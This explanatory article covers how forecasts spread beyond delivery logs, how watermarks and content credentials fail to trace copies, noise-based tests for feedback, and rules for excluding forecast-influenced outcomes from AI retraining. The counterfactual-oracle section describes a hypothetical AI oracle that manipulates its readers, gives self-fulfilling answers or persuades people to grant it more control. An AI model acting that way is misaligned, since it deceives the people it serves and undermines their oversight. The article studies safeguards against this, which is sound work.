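Onward sharing occurs when the first recipient of a forecast passes it to people or systems that the delivery log does not cover. For example, the log can show that a supplier received an emailed forecast at 14:10. If the supplier's finance director forwards the email to a bank at 14:30, the log does not record this, because the second message does not pass through the forecasting service's systems.

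A recipient may forward a forecast by email, which keeps the original wording, or share a screenshot, which turns the text into an image. A journalist may reduce two pages of analysis to "about a one-in-three chance". A client's software may collect forecasts through a data feed and then show them to 300 employees or use them to cut a customer's credit limit automatically, but the service logs one delivery. An AI chatbot that searches the web may find a published forecast and repeat it to thousands of people, while the service's log contains at most one request for the page.

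When a service has already shown a forecast to clients, it usually drops the label whether or not they pass the forecast on. Onward sharing does matter if the service keeps labels whose recipients seem unable to affect the event, since an academic might pass a forecast about a bank to the bank's regulator. Leaks of withheld forecasts matter most, because the service treats those labels as unexposed outcomes. A withheld forecast might get out through an employee, or through a data feed that ignores the result of the draw.

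### How a leak changes the estimate

In the example with 1,000 questions, the service withheld 40 prominent forecasts, and each of those questions has a weight of 10. Suppose clients read 20 of the 40 through a leak. Those 20 settle as yes at the exposed rate of 70%, giving 14 yeses, and the other 20 settle as yes at 50%, giving 10. After weighting, the 24 yeses count as 240. Adding the 60 weighted yeses from the routine questions gives 300 in 1,000, so the leak raises the estimate of the unexposed rate from 26% to 30%.

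The same leak among routine questions would also add 4 yeses, but each would have a weight of only 1.25, so the estimate would move only to 26.5%. A service with limited time should therefore look for leaks among the questions with the highest propensities. These are also the questions in the news, so people probably have the most reason to pass on their forecasts.

Finding some of the leaks still leaves much of the error in place. If the service identifies and drops 10 of the 20 leaked questions, 30 prominent questions remain, with 17 yeses and a weight of about 13.3 each. The estimate falls to 28.7%. Dropping half the leaked questions removes only a third of the error, because their share of the withheld prominent set falls from half to a third.

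Dropping leaked questions can make the estimate worse. Suppose the 20 leaked questions were all about stories that were becoming more active, and 80% would have settled as yes without exposure. The other 20 were about quiet stories, with a rate of 20%. All 20 leaked questions then settle as yes, along with 4 of the others, so the estimate is again 30%, which is 4 points too high. If the service finds and drops every leaked question, the 20 that remain each have a weight of 20, and the estimate falls to 14%, which is 12 points too low.

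A safer approach is to keep the leaked questions and treat the outcomes they would have had without exposure as unknown. The estimate is then 10% if all 20 would have been no and 30% if all would have been yes. That range is wide, but it includes the true 26%.

### Links unique to each recipient

The simplest tracer is a link that differs for each client. If someone opens client R-58c1's link from a network the client has never used, the email has probably been forwarded, and the service has a record of when the link was opened. The service can't identify the reader, who may be the client travelling. Some security software also opens every link in incoming mail, which produces false alarms.

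The link detects nothing if the number is in the body of the email, because the second reader has no need to click. A service could leave the number out and make clients log in to see it. This would catch more sharing but be less convenient, and a client who has logged in could still take a screenshot or read the number out over the phone.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace misuse. A forecasting service could do something similar by giving one client 69.6% and another 70.2%. A copy with the exact figure would then point to the client it came from, but anyone could remove the mark by rounding to 70%. Such marks would also reveal who shared what, the kind of information that pseudonyms in the exposure log are meant to protect.

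### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest lists where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. A cryptographic signature ties the manifest to the file, so later changes are detectable. A forecasting service could include the question's ID and the release time in the manifest of each chart or report. Anyone who found an intact copy could then match it to a single entry in the log.

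However, copies often lose the manifest. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which treats a manifest as evidence only when it is present. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried the credentials and posted it to eight platforms, all of which removed them.

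A larger test a year later had a similar result. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files contained machine-readable signals of their AI origin. The team posted the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which together labeled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated. When the team downloaded the posts, most of the signals were gone. The signals that remained were ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read, including SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. TikTok also added its own credentials to record its AI label. These would show that a file was AI-made but not which forecast it contained.

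Few images on news sites have credentials to begin with. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news organizations, regularly checks for them. In July 2026, its *C2PA content credentials* reported credentials on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), and four of the 15 were on the council's own website. One image had changed after signing, and the certificate for another had expired.

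If a platform strips the credentials from an image, a watermark can partly make up for the loss. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using the watermark to hold a pointer to the credentials, so that people can recover them. A forecasting service could put the question's ID in the watermark of every chart it publishes, and the Rijsbosch test suggests that some watermarks of this kind would survive an upload. The service would still have to find the copy, though, and it can't search private chats.

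Most forecasts are passed on as text, and C2PA has a separate method for text. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that it converts each byte of the manifest into one of 256 invisible Unicode characters, which should stay with the words when they are copied and pasted. They suggest that one reason for the method may be the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format. They also object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for using these characters. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, C2PA's specification advises using it only where nothing else is feasible.

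The invisible characters form a single run, so a reader who copies one sentence of a report may leave them behind. They also disappear if someone retypes the text, paraphrases it or takes a screenshot.

### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it needs no hidden characters. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) designed one so that Google could recognize its own translations and discard them before training its next translation system, a purpose close to the one here. The system learned from pairs of web pages in two languages, and some of those pages were themselves machine translations. The team searched the pages' code for translation plug-ins and found that plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5% of the Hindi–English and 41.9% of the Galician–English,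 the three highest shares.

For each sentence, their system produced 100 candidate translations. A secret hash function turned each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, which would normally contain about as many of one as of the other. The system then favored candidates with an unusual number of 1s, unless they were much worse translations. To test a document, it joined the bits from all the sentences and calculated the probability of getting at least x ones in n bits by chance:

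p-value = Σ C(n, i) · 0.5ⁿ, summed from i = x to n

If a document has 60 ones in 100 bits, the p-value is about 0.03, low enough to discard the document under the team's threshold of 0.05. If it has 6 ones in 10 bits, the share of ones is the same but the p-value is 0.38, so the test cannot distinguish the document from an ordinary one.

For French, the system recognized 85% of watermarked text by word count, with a small loss in translation quality. Editing one word would scramble the bits for its whole sentence, so Venugopal and colleagues also tried hashing overlapping sequences of three to five words, which lowered recognition to 77%. They expected this second version to withstand small edits, but measured recognition only on unedited translations. Across four languages and both versions, the false alarm rate ranged from 1.8% to 7.5%.

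A forecasting service can't copy this procedure directly. In translation, the watermarked text is the training data, so finding the mark is enough reason to discard the text. An outcome label is a yes or a no and can't carry a mark. A watermarked copy of a forecast shows that the text was circulating, but the service must still work out which question it concerns and whether the copy appeared before the event.

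A restated probability is also too short to watermark. KGW, a widely studied scheme for language models, uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into "green" and "red" ones at each step, and makes the model favor green. If half of all tokens are green, an unwatermarked text of T tokens is entirely green with probability 0.5^T. The phrase "70%" is about two tokens long, so it would be entirely green by chance about one time in four. Even if a watermark made every token green, the text would need 7 tokens to bring this probability below 1%, and 20 to bring it below one in a million, which is closer to what a search of the whole web would require. Choosing 71% over 70% because it happened to be green would also change the forecast.

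Researchers usually test watermarks on much longer passages. *TextSeal* (2026) checks for false alarms on passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses passages of 300 to 1,500. A full forecast report might be that long, but a journalist's summary rarely would be.

Paraphrasing removes much of the watermark signal even from long texts. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared their watermark with eight others before and after four programs rewrote the text. The table gives the percentage of watermarked web texts that some of the detectors still recognized, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%.

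| Watermark | Original text | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SynthID | 100.0 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| PMark | 94.8 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| AliMark | 99.2 | 69.6 | 83.6 | 37.0 | 36.0 |

Pegasus and Parrot rewrite one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrite whole texts and often split or merge sentences. PMark and AliMark survive rewriting better than methods that mark individual words because they mark the meaning of each sentence. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current chatbot summarizing a forecast would probably change the text at least as much.

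Other recent results vary widely. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that one paraphrase cut detection of its watermark to 34.9% on one language model and 57.0% on another. *SAMark* (2026) reports 88.1% detection after document-level rewriting of book summaries, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. If that result carries over to forecast reports, a service could recognize most rewritten copies of its long reports, but it still couldn't recognize a number quoted on its own.

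Detectors may also do worse outside the laboratory. In an experiment in *Watermarking* (2026), a provider set its detector's thresholds on clean output, then applied them to text in circulation. The share of watermarked documents it missed rose from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%. The false-alarm rate also depends on the type of text. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. The SynthID detector's actual rate averaged 0.4% on Wikipedia articles but 34% on computer code. Forecast reports contain many numbers and stock phrases, so a service would need to measure false alarms on its own unmarked reports. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends specifying the text length any detector supports and its expected error rate, and treating a match as one piece of evidence, not as proof.

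### Searching the web after release

A service can also search the web for its forecasts by combining the subject of the question with the number it forecast. This can find press quotations that have lost every link, credential and watermark. For each match, the service should save a copy of the page and the date it appeared, to check whether the quotation came before the event. A service that excludes every question it answered in public doesn't need these searches to decide which of those questions to exclude, but it can use them to look for withheld forecasts that have leaked.

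Searches miss private messages, most pages behind paywalls and text inside images. They also miss chatbot answers, which exist only in each user's conversation. Staff could ask several chatbots the forecast question each week and save the replies, but other users may get different answers.

Searches can also produce false matches. If a newspaper reports a 70% chance that a bank will cut its dividend, the figure may come from a different forecaster or a betting market. A search just before release would show who was already giving that number. Press quotations usually name their source, but readers have no standard way to verify the attribution. The questions at IPTC's autumn 2026 meeting included whether a quote "could be traced back to its source, with cryptographic proof".

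A match on any of these tracers is evidence of exposure, but someone may have passed the forecast on even if there is no match.

### Measuring influence without tracing copies

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to detect feedback without knowing how a prediction spreads. Its example is a search engine that predicts which results are news. If the search engine displays those results more prominently, more people click on them, and the extra clicks make the results look even more like news. In a large company, many such systems feed into one another, and engineers can't list every path by which a prediction might return to the system that made it.

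Their solution is to add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, and to log that number. If the original prediction is ŷ and the noise is ν, the system uses ŷ + ν. Because ν is random, it is unrelated to anything else that affects later predictions. If later predictions tend to be higher where ν was positive and lower where it was negative, the earlier predictions must have caused the difference, by whatever route.

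For feedback in proportion to the prediction, the estimated slope is:

β̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

A slope of 0.2 means that raising today's prediction by 10 points raises the next one by 2 points. The standard error over n predictions is approximately:

SE = (standard deviation of the next prediction) / (σ · √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. More noise makes the estimate more precise but the predictions less accurate. Wager and colleagues also extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps at a threshold, as it might if a search engine featured only results that scored above a cutoff.

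A pilot study tested the method on a classifier in a live search engine that was about to be connected to other predictive systems. It used about 100,000 data points from historical logs, fitting the model on half and simulating feedback on the other half with about six rules that raised certain inputs after a positive prediction. The noise added to predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. An increase of one standard deviation would move a prediction of 70% to about 72%. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not exactly, even though the simulated rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. Because the feedback was simulated, the pilot shows that the method can detect feedback of a known size, but not how much feedback the live system had.

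### Adapting the noise test to outcomes

Wager and colleagues looked for effects on later predictions. To look for influence on events, a forecasting service could replace the next prediction with the outcome label Y. This is an adaptation of their method, which they did not test on outcomes:

β̂ = Cov(Y, ν) / Var(ν), with SE = (standard deviation of Y) / (σ · √n)

For yes/no questions that settle as yes about half the time, the standard deviation of Y is 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points, the standard error is 0.5/(0.05 · √n), or 10/√n. The earlier biased-coin example had an influence strength, or slope, of 0.2, which equals two standard errors when there are about 10,000 questions. With that many, the service would still have only about an even chance of getting an estimate above two standard errors. It would need nearly 20,000 questions for an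 80% chance.

Wager and colleagues show that first subtracting what the original prediction leads one to expect can improve precision. A forecasting service could subtract its original forecast from each label. With the Brier score of 0.179 that Turtel and colleagues reported for their trained model, this would reduce the number of questions required from 10,000 to about 7,200. Doubling the noise to ten points would reduce the original 10,000 to 2,500.

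The noise reduces accuracy only modestly. If the forecasts don't influence outcomes, independent noise raises the expected Brier score by its variance, which is 0.0025 for a standard deviation of five percentage points and 0.01 for ten. A forecast of 2% can't be lowered by five points, so it would be better for a service to add the noise in log-odds, as Wager and colleagues did, and measure the slope on that scale. The service should also tell clients about the noise, since some may make decisions at a strict threshold.

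Everyone who sees a forecast needs to see the same noise. If ten clients who influence the event equally each got their own random number, the noise in their average forecast would have only a tenth of the variance, and the service would need about ten times as many questions. The individually marked forecasts described earlier would therefore weaken this test.

The test still works when recipients pass a forecast on, because the noise is part of the published number. If the service publishes 72% instead of 70%, a forwarded email, a screenshot and a chatbot's answer will all show 72%. Rounding hides most small changes but enlarges others. A journalist who rounds to the nearest ten will print 70% for a forecast of 74%, but 80% if noise has raised it to 76%. Over many questions with evenly spread forecasts, rounding leaves the average effect of the noise about the same.

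In principle, the service could use this to detect leaks. It would add noise to withheld forecasts too, store only the noisy version where staff can see it, and test whether the labels of withheld questions vary with the noise. But with the 40 withheld prominent questions in the example, the standard error would be about 1.6, eight times the slope of 0.2 it would be trying to detect. The service would have to pool withheld questions over many years to detect a slope that small.

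The noise test misses any effect that does not depend on the forecast's value. Wager and colleagues note that their method cannot identify this constant effect. In the 1,000-question example, showing a forecast raises the chance of a yes by 20 percentage points regardless of its value, perhaps because clients start paying attention to the company. The noise test would find a slope of zero. Randomly showing some forecasts and withholding others does reveal the effect, which is about 4.5 standard errors for the 600 routine questions alone. But this comparison depends on withheld forecasts staying withheld. For prominent questions, the leak described above would shrink the gap between shown and withheld forecasts from 20 points to 10.

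The slope is also an average over all questions. If half the forecasts are self-fulfilling with a slope of 0.2 and the other half are self-defeating with a slope of −0.2, the average is zero even though every forecast influences its outcome. The service can estimate separate slopes for banks, suppliers and elections, but then each group needs thousands of questions.

For the same reason, the test cannot show that any individual label was unaffected by its forecast. A slope near zero across 10,000 questions would suggest that the numbers have little influence on average, but the forecast about Harlow Castings could still have caused that company's missed payment.

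## Which resolved questions AI forecasting systems may retrain on

A forecasting service can't test every outcome label for influence from its own forecasts, so it needs to decide in advance which resolved questions it may train on. The strictest rule for live questions is to train only on those whose forecasts nobody read. The idea comes from AI safety research about systems far more capable than any current forecasting model.

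### The counterfactual oracle

In this research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered an oracle so capable that it could raise its score by manipulating its readers. It might give a self-fulfilling answer, or one that persuades people to give the oracle more control. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

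After the oracle answers, a random event called an erasure occurs with some small probability. If it occurs, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is:

reward = I · S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, so an honest estimate gets the best average score. Only erased answers can receive a nonzero score, so the oracle does best by forecasting the unexposed outcome, which means reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

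Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. If nobody read the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of its unexposed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on forecasts that people read. For a company with an unexposed profit of 6, for example, the network learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read that forecast.

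If the network had instead retrained on the profits that readers saw, its forecast would have risen from 6 to 7.8, then to about 8.9, and eventually to 10.5. At 10.5 the forecast matches the profit, but both are 75% above what the company would have earned without the forecast. The erasure rule therefore makes published forecasts less accurate in exchange for labels that show the unexposed outcome.

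The rule also limits which questions a service can use. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn from this question only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A forecasting service would have the same problem if a client funded projects only after seeing a favorable forecast, because questions whose forecasts were withheld would never get a label.

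*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design in which people can read every answer, because answers are erased only in the world model that the system uses for planning. The answers are then only as good as that model's predictions of what would happen if nobody read them, and a service that never withholds a forecast cannot check those predictions directly.

### Skipping the update

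Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the proposal as ordinary machine learning, where an erasure means that the developers have selected a case for training. Training continues while the system is in use so that it can adapt as the world changes. The oracle must not influence whoever produces the labels. People may look at the question, but the oracle's answer must stay isolated until the score is computed.

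The post quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that the random selection should happen after the system has given its answer. If the system can't predict the selection, cases used for training won't differ systematically from cases that people read. A forecasting service should therefore save each forecast before randomly deciding whether to show it. If it decides first and the model has access to the decision, the model could learn to forecast differently when its forecasts will be withheld.

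In the online debate about the design, one participant asked why the oracle should get a zero for answers people had read, when the developers could just skip the learning step. Another agreed that skipping would work, and worried that a history of mostly zeros could stop the oracle from learning anything useful.

Under the logarithmic reward described earlier, a forecast scores zero only if it was completely certain and right, and below zero otherwise. A service that entered a zero for every forecast its clients had read would therefore give those forecasts the best possible score. This would do no harm in the training method that Turtel and colleagues used, because all four attempts at a question would get the same zero, none would score above the group's average, and the model wouldn't change. But a method that compares scores across questions would push the model toward whatever forecasts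 it had published. Leaving those questions out of training avoids the problem with either method.

Wei Dai at first argued that self-confirming predictions can't happen if only a simple, secure scoring system sees the answer, but later noted a change of mind. Alex Turner had objected that the label comes from the physical world, which a capable enough system might affect by means other than its answer. Today's forecasting services are more likely to influence outcomes through people. For example, an employee who trades on a forecast withheld from clients can influence the outcome.

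### Published training pipelines

Two published pipelines and one detailed proposal show what developers currently record.

Turtel and colleagues generated questions from news articles and trained their model on events that had already happened, with forecast horizons from days to several weeks. They excluded articles with missing or ambiguous publication times and questions that their labeling model could not resolve with high confidence. Training improved the Brier score and cut the model's average calibration error on Metaculus questions from 0.22 to 0.10. The model could not have influenced the training events, but other forecasters may have published forecasts of them beforehand. Turtel and colleagues do not log exposures, and they write that they are still exploring feedback loops in deployment.

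Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, also trained a model on past events, but with a much larger set of questions. One language model wrote up to three questions for each of about 248,000 news articles, and another removed invalid questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They added 2,000 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The trained model has 8 billion parameters, but its forecasts on 302 later questions scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 15 times as large.

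Each of their news questions comes with a link to its source article and a resolution date, which is the earlier of the date the question-writing model proposed and the article's publication date. Using this date as an exposure cutoff would be risky because it can fall before the event. If the model proposes May 1 for an event that happened on May 10, a forecast that clients received on May 5 would appear to have come after the event, and the service would keep a label that the forecast could have influenced.

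Most of the precautions Chandak and colleagues take are meant to keep the answer from leaking into the question or the reading material. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting. A date filter on news articles prevents such leaks, but it doesn't prevent a forecast from influencing the outcome. The researchers describe no exposure log and no rule for handling outcomes influenced by forecasts.

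*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes but does not implement a pipeline that would combine questions from prediction markets, public databases and web pages. This would produce more than 100,000 training examples, compared with about 10,000 in earlier work. Each question would have a question date and a resolution date. The paper calls for research on self-fulfilling forecasts, such as when an AI system's prediction of a recession affects investor sentiment, but it doesn't propose an exposure log or an exclusion rule.

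One of their suggestions would give forecasts a new way to influence labels. For unresolved questions, they propose using a later market price as the label, or the model's own later forecast if no market exists. Suppose a service publishes a forecast of 80% when the market price implies 60%, and traders respond by moving the price to 70%. If the service then trains on the new price, its forecast has moved its own label by 10 points. This can happen even when a forecast can't affect the outcome, as with a question about a comet's orbit, because readers can still move the price. For price-based labels, any forecast released before the service recorded the price should count as an exposure.

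### AI systems that forecast live

When a model trains on past events, developers have to stop it from finding the answers. *ForeDreamer* (2026) notes that live benchmarks such as FutureX and Prophet Arena, which uses real market questions, reduce this problem because their questions are settled after the models have answered. But a forecast made before the outcome can also influence it.

AI systems now forecast open questions on benchmarks, in contests and on prediction markets. FutureX releases new questions and updates its ranking every week. Metaculus has run a series of contests that compare AI systems with expert human forecasters. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that traded through a live Polymarket account, and cites an experiment in which six leading models each traded with $10,000 on the Kalshi exchange for 57 days.

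A page that shows each system's current probability exposes every forecast on it, but a ranking published after the questions resolve comes too late to affect the outcomes. A service that enters a contest therefore needs to log when the organizer makes individual forecasts visible. Trading on a forecast exposes it indirectly, because a large enough purchase raises the price everyone else sees.

Some developers train on market questions after they settle. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) built its training environment from more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let the model search for evidence published before each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30–40%. On 265 questions the model slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The model made its training forecasts after the events, so those forecasts couldn't have influenced the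 outcomes. But each question had a public market price while it was open, and other AI systems may have been trading in that market.

By contrast, *Beyond Forecasting* does not train its forecasting model. The paper says large-scale training on live markets is infeasible because every exploratory trade costs real money.

A system can also learn from outcomes without changing its parameters. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores written lessons from past questions and forecasts each new question twice, once with the relevant lessons and once without. When the outcome is known, it raises the weight of lessons that improved the score and lowers the weight of those that hurt it. On 500 Prophet Arena questions spanning ten weeks, this improved the Brier score by 20.8%. Comparing the two forecasts does not measure whether a forecast affected the event. If a published warning led a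 company to avoid default, the system could store the lesson that such warnings are exaggerated. An exclusion rule therefore has to cover stored lessons as well as training data.

EvoForesight, the system described in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the full cycle of live forecasting and retraining. Every day it reads news from 125 websites and writes questions that will resolve the next day. One group of AI agents gathers evidence while a question is open, and another turns that evidence into a forecast. Once the outcome is known, the forecasting agents train on the saved evidence. Over two rounds of training, one model's Brier score improved by about 3%. The full system ranked first on FutureX for three weeks in a row.

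EvoForesight's record of each question has identifiers for the event and the outcome, the answer format, the creation time and the forecast deadline. None of these fields shows whether anyone received the forecast. This probably matters little now, because the system trains on questions it generated, and nobody could do much in one day to change the result of a weightlifting final or an air-quality reading. It would matter if a company sold the forecasts and extended the horizon to several months.

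The system also searches for its failed forecasts and writes harder questions of the same kind. If a published warning prevented a default, the forecast would count as a failure, and the system would write more questions about companies in similar trouble. A service with this feature should apply its exclusion rule before choosing new questions as well as before training.

None of these systems has a documented rule for excluding from retraining the outcomes that its forecasts could have influenced. According to Fybish and Susnjak, the main response to such influence in supervised machine learning is to retrain the model, which adapts it to the influenced data without removing that data.

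### Candidate rules

Each rule below compares T, the time the outcome became fixed, with the first time that one of these things happened:

- F: any version of the system forecast the question.
- A: any person or outside system could have received that forecast, even privately.
- P: the public could have seen the forecast.
- R: any person or outside system could have received the system's forecast on a related question.
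- O: the public could have seen another system's forecast on the same question.

Anything that never happened counts as coming after T.

| Rule | Keep the label only if |
|---|---|
| Date | F is after T |
| Never published | A is after T |
| Publicly answered | P is after T |
| Related questions | A and R are both after T |
| Other systems | A, R and O are all after T |

A forecast is "never published" here only if no client received it. The date rule has to count forecasts by every version of the system. For example, EvoForesight's training forecasts come after the event, but the system had already forecast the same question live.

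Some systems forecast an event repeatedly as it approaches. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides a practice environment for this, in which an agent can carry a notebook from one date to the next. All the forecasts of an event share one outcome, so a live service that forecasts this way must treat the whole series as exposed once it releases any forecast in it.

The next table applies the rules to five invented questions.

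| Question | What happened | Date | Never published | Publicly answered | Related questions | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the plaintiff win a patent case? | The system first forecast it a year after the ruling, but another company's AI had published a forecast beforehand | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Will a small supplier miss a loan payment? | The service made a live forecast and withheld it from everyone | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
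| Will Harlow Castings miss a loan payment? | An account manager emailed the forecast to one supplier | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Will a regional bank fail this year? | The service withheld this forecast but published one about the bank's credit rating | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Will the central bank cut rates in June? | The service published the forecast on its website | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |

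The publicly answered rule is too weak for a service with private clients. It keeps the Harlow Castings label, although the one supplier who read the forecast could have cut off the company's credit. The date rule is stricter than necessary, because it drops the small supplier's label even though nobody received the forecast. A service that used only the date rule could never retrain on questions it had forecast live.

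The never-published rule handles both of these questions correctly but keeps the bank-failure question in the retraining data. Depositors could have read the credit-rating forecast and withdrawn their money, much as the simulated kidney-injury warnings changed which hospital patients died. The related-questions rule excludes that question, so it is the best default of the five.

A weakness of excluding questions related to a published forecast is that someone has to decide which questions are related. EvoForesight gives the event and the outcome separate identifiers, which would let software find every question about the same event. Links between different events, such as a downgrade and a bank failure, take more judgment. The service should list these links before the outcomes are known, so that the labels can't affect the choice. It should also keep the list narrow, because if all banks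 count as related, publishing one bank forecast will remove every open bank question from the retraining data.

### Forecasts from other systems

Armstrong and O'Rourke write that after an oracle's answer is erased, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then learn to predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Competing companies can't easily follow this advice. If two companies forecast the same questions and each independently withholds a random 10% of its forecasts, each will still publish forecasts on about 90% of the questions the other withholds. They could fix this by using the same random draw for each question, but they would then have to agree on which forecasts not to sell.

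Withholding a forecast achieves very little if another service publishes a similar one, such as 72% when the withheld forecast is 70%. Systems that share an underlying language model may well give similar answers, and the 23 forecasting systems that Chen and colleagues compared ran on only four models.

Dropping every question that another system has answered would still remove too many questions, including many of those that people care about most. If market prices count as forecasts, it would also remove all of the Polymarket questions that Afifi and colleagues used. Market prices combine the judgments of many traders, and people respond to them as they do to other news.

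A more workable policy is to record O for every question and exclude the label only if the other forecast copies the service's own forecast or comes from the same company or underlying model. The remaining labels show what happens without this service's forecast when other forecasts exist. A service that also needs to learn how events turn out without any AI forecasts will have few labels to train on, and probably fewer as more systems publish.

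### Leaving out the most important questions

The main objection to any of these rules is that the questions a service answers in public are often the most important ones. Turtel and colleagues note that Metaculus questions often concern more prominent events than the questions they generated. A system trained only on obscure events might do badly on elections, wars and financial crises. Reweighting can't help if the service publishes all its forecasts about such events.

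Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, on 20,000 open-ended news questions, or on 10,000 of each. The model improved on yes/no questions from Metaculus only when its training included Manifold questions. In their final dataset, the 2,000 Metaculus questions were less than 4% of the total but were the only yes/no questions, so a rule that excluded them could do disproportionate damage.

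But this experiment changed the format of the questions as well as their source. Turtel and colleagues trained a model only on yes/no questions generated from news, and it still improved substantially on Metaculus questions. Because the two teams used different models and methods, the comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that a service can replace many public questions with unpublished ones in the same format.

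Many public questions are also safe to keep, because their outcomes are fixed before anyone reports them. A country's inflation rate for March depends on prices in March, so a forecast published on April 2 can't change it, even if the statistics office doesn't report the rate until mid-April. Lee and colleagues propose drawing questions from public economic and weather databases, which could supply many questions of this kind. However, a model trained on them may learn to estimate last month's figures without getting better at predicting next year's politics.

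A service might also make an exception for events that readers can't affect, such as eclipses. It should define these exceptions by type of question before the outcomes are known. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a looser category of questions, where publishing an answer does not change which answer is best. This category is too loose for a service that publishes probabilities. If publication raises the chance of an event from 60% to 75%, "yes" remains the best answer, but a model trained on such labels will learn a probability that is 15 points too high.

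For important questions that readers can affect, the service can withhold a few forecasts at random to obtain unexposed labels. Where that would be unsafe or unacceptable to clients, it will have no such labels. It can still use the published questions to measure how accurate its forecasts are for readers, but not how accurately it predicts unexposed outcomes.

Some clients may prefer a forecast of what will actually happen, including the effect of the forecast itself. In the company-profit example, a trader would rather be told 7.8 than 6. But for warnings, the unexposed forecast is usually more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want someone to act on its predictions and so make them wrong. If a service retrains on questions about disasters that its warnings prevented, its later warnings will be weaker, and people will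 have less reason to act.

The importance of public questions is a good reason to withhold some forecasts at random and to write more unpublished questions on similar topics. It does little to justify training on influenced labels, because distorted forecasts do the most harm on the most important questions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on logs and feedback loops only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

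Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. Exclusion and reweighting could both do this, but the article does not prescribe a method. It is also somewhat unclear whether "continue to learn" covers models that developers retrain offline every few months, or only those that update themselves in use.

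The high-risk category includes several kinds of forecasting about individuals, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, where the act allows it. It also covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, and many medical devices, which could include hospital warning systems. A service that forecasts elections, interest rates or company defaults for general readers would usually fall outside the category, but a system intended to influence how people vote would be high-risk. The creditworthiness entry applies only to people, so the Harlow Castings forecast would not qualify.

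As adopted, the act applied these requirements to most of the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Providers can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

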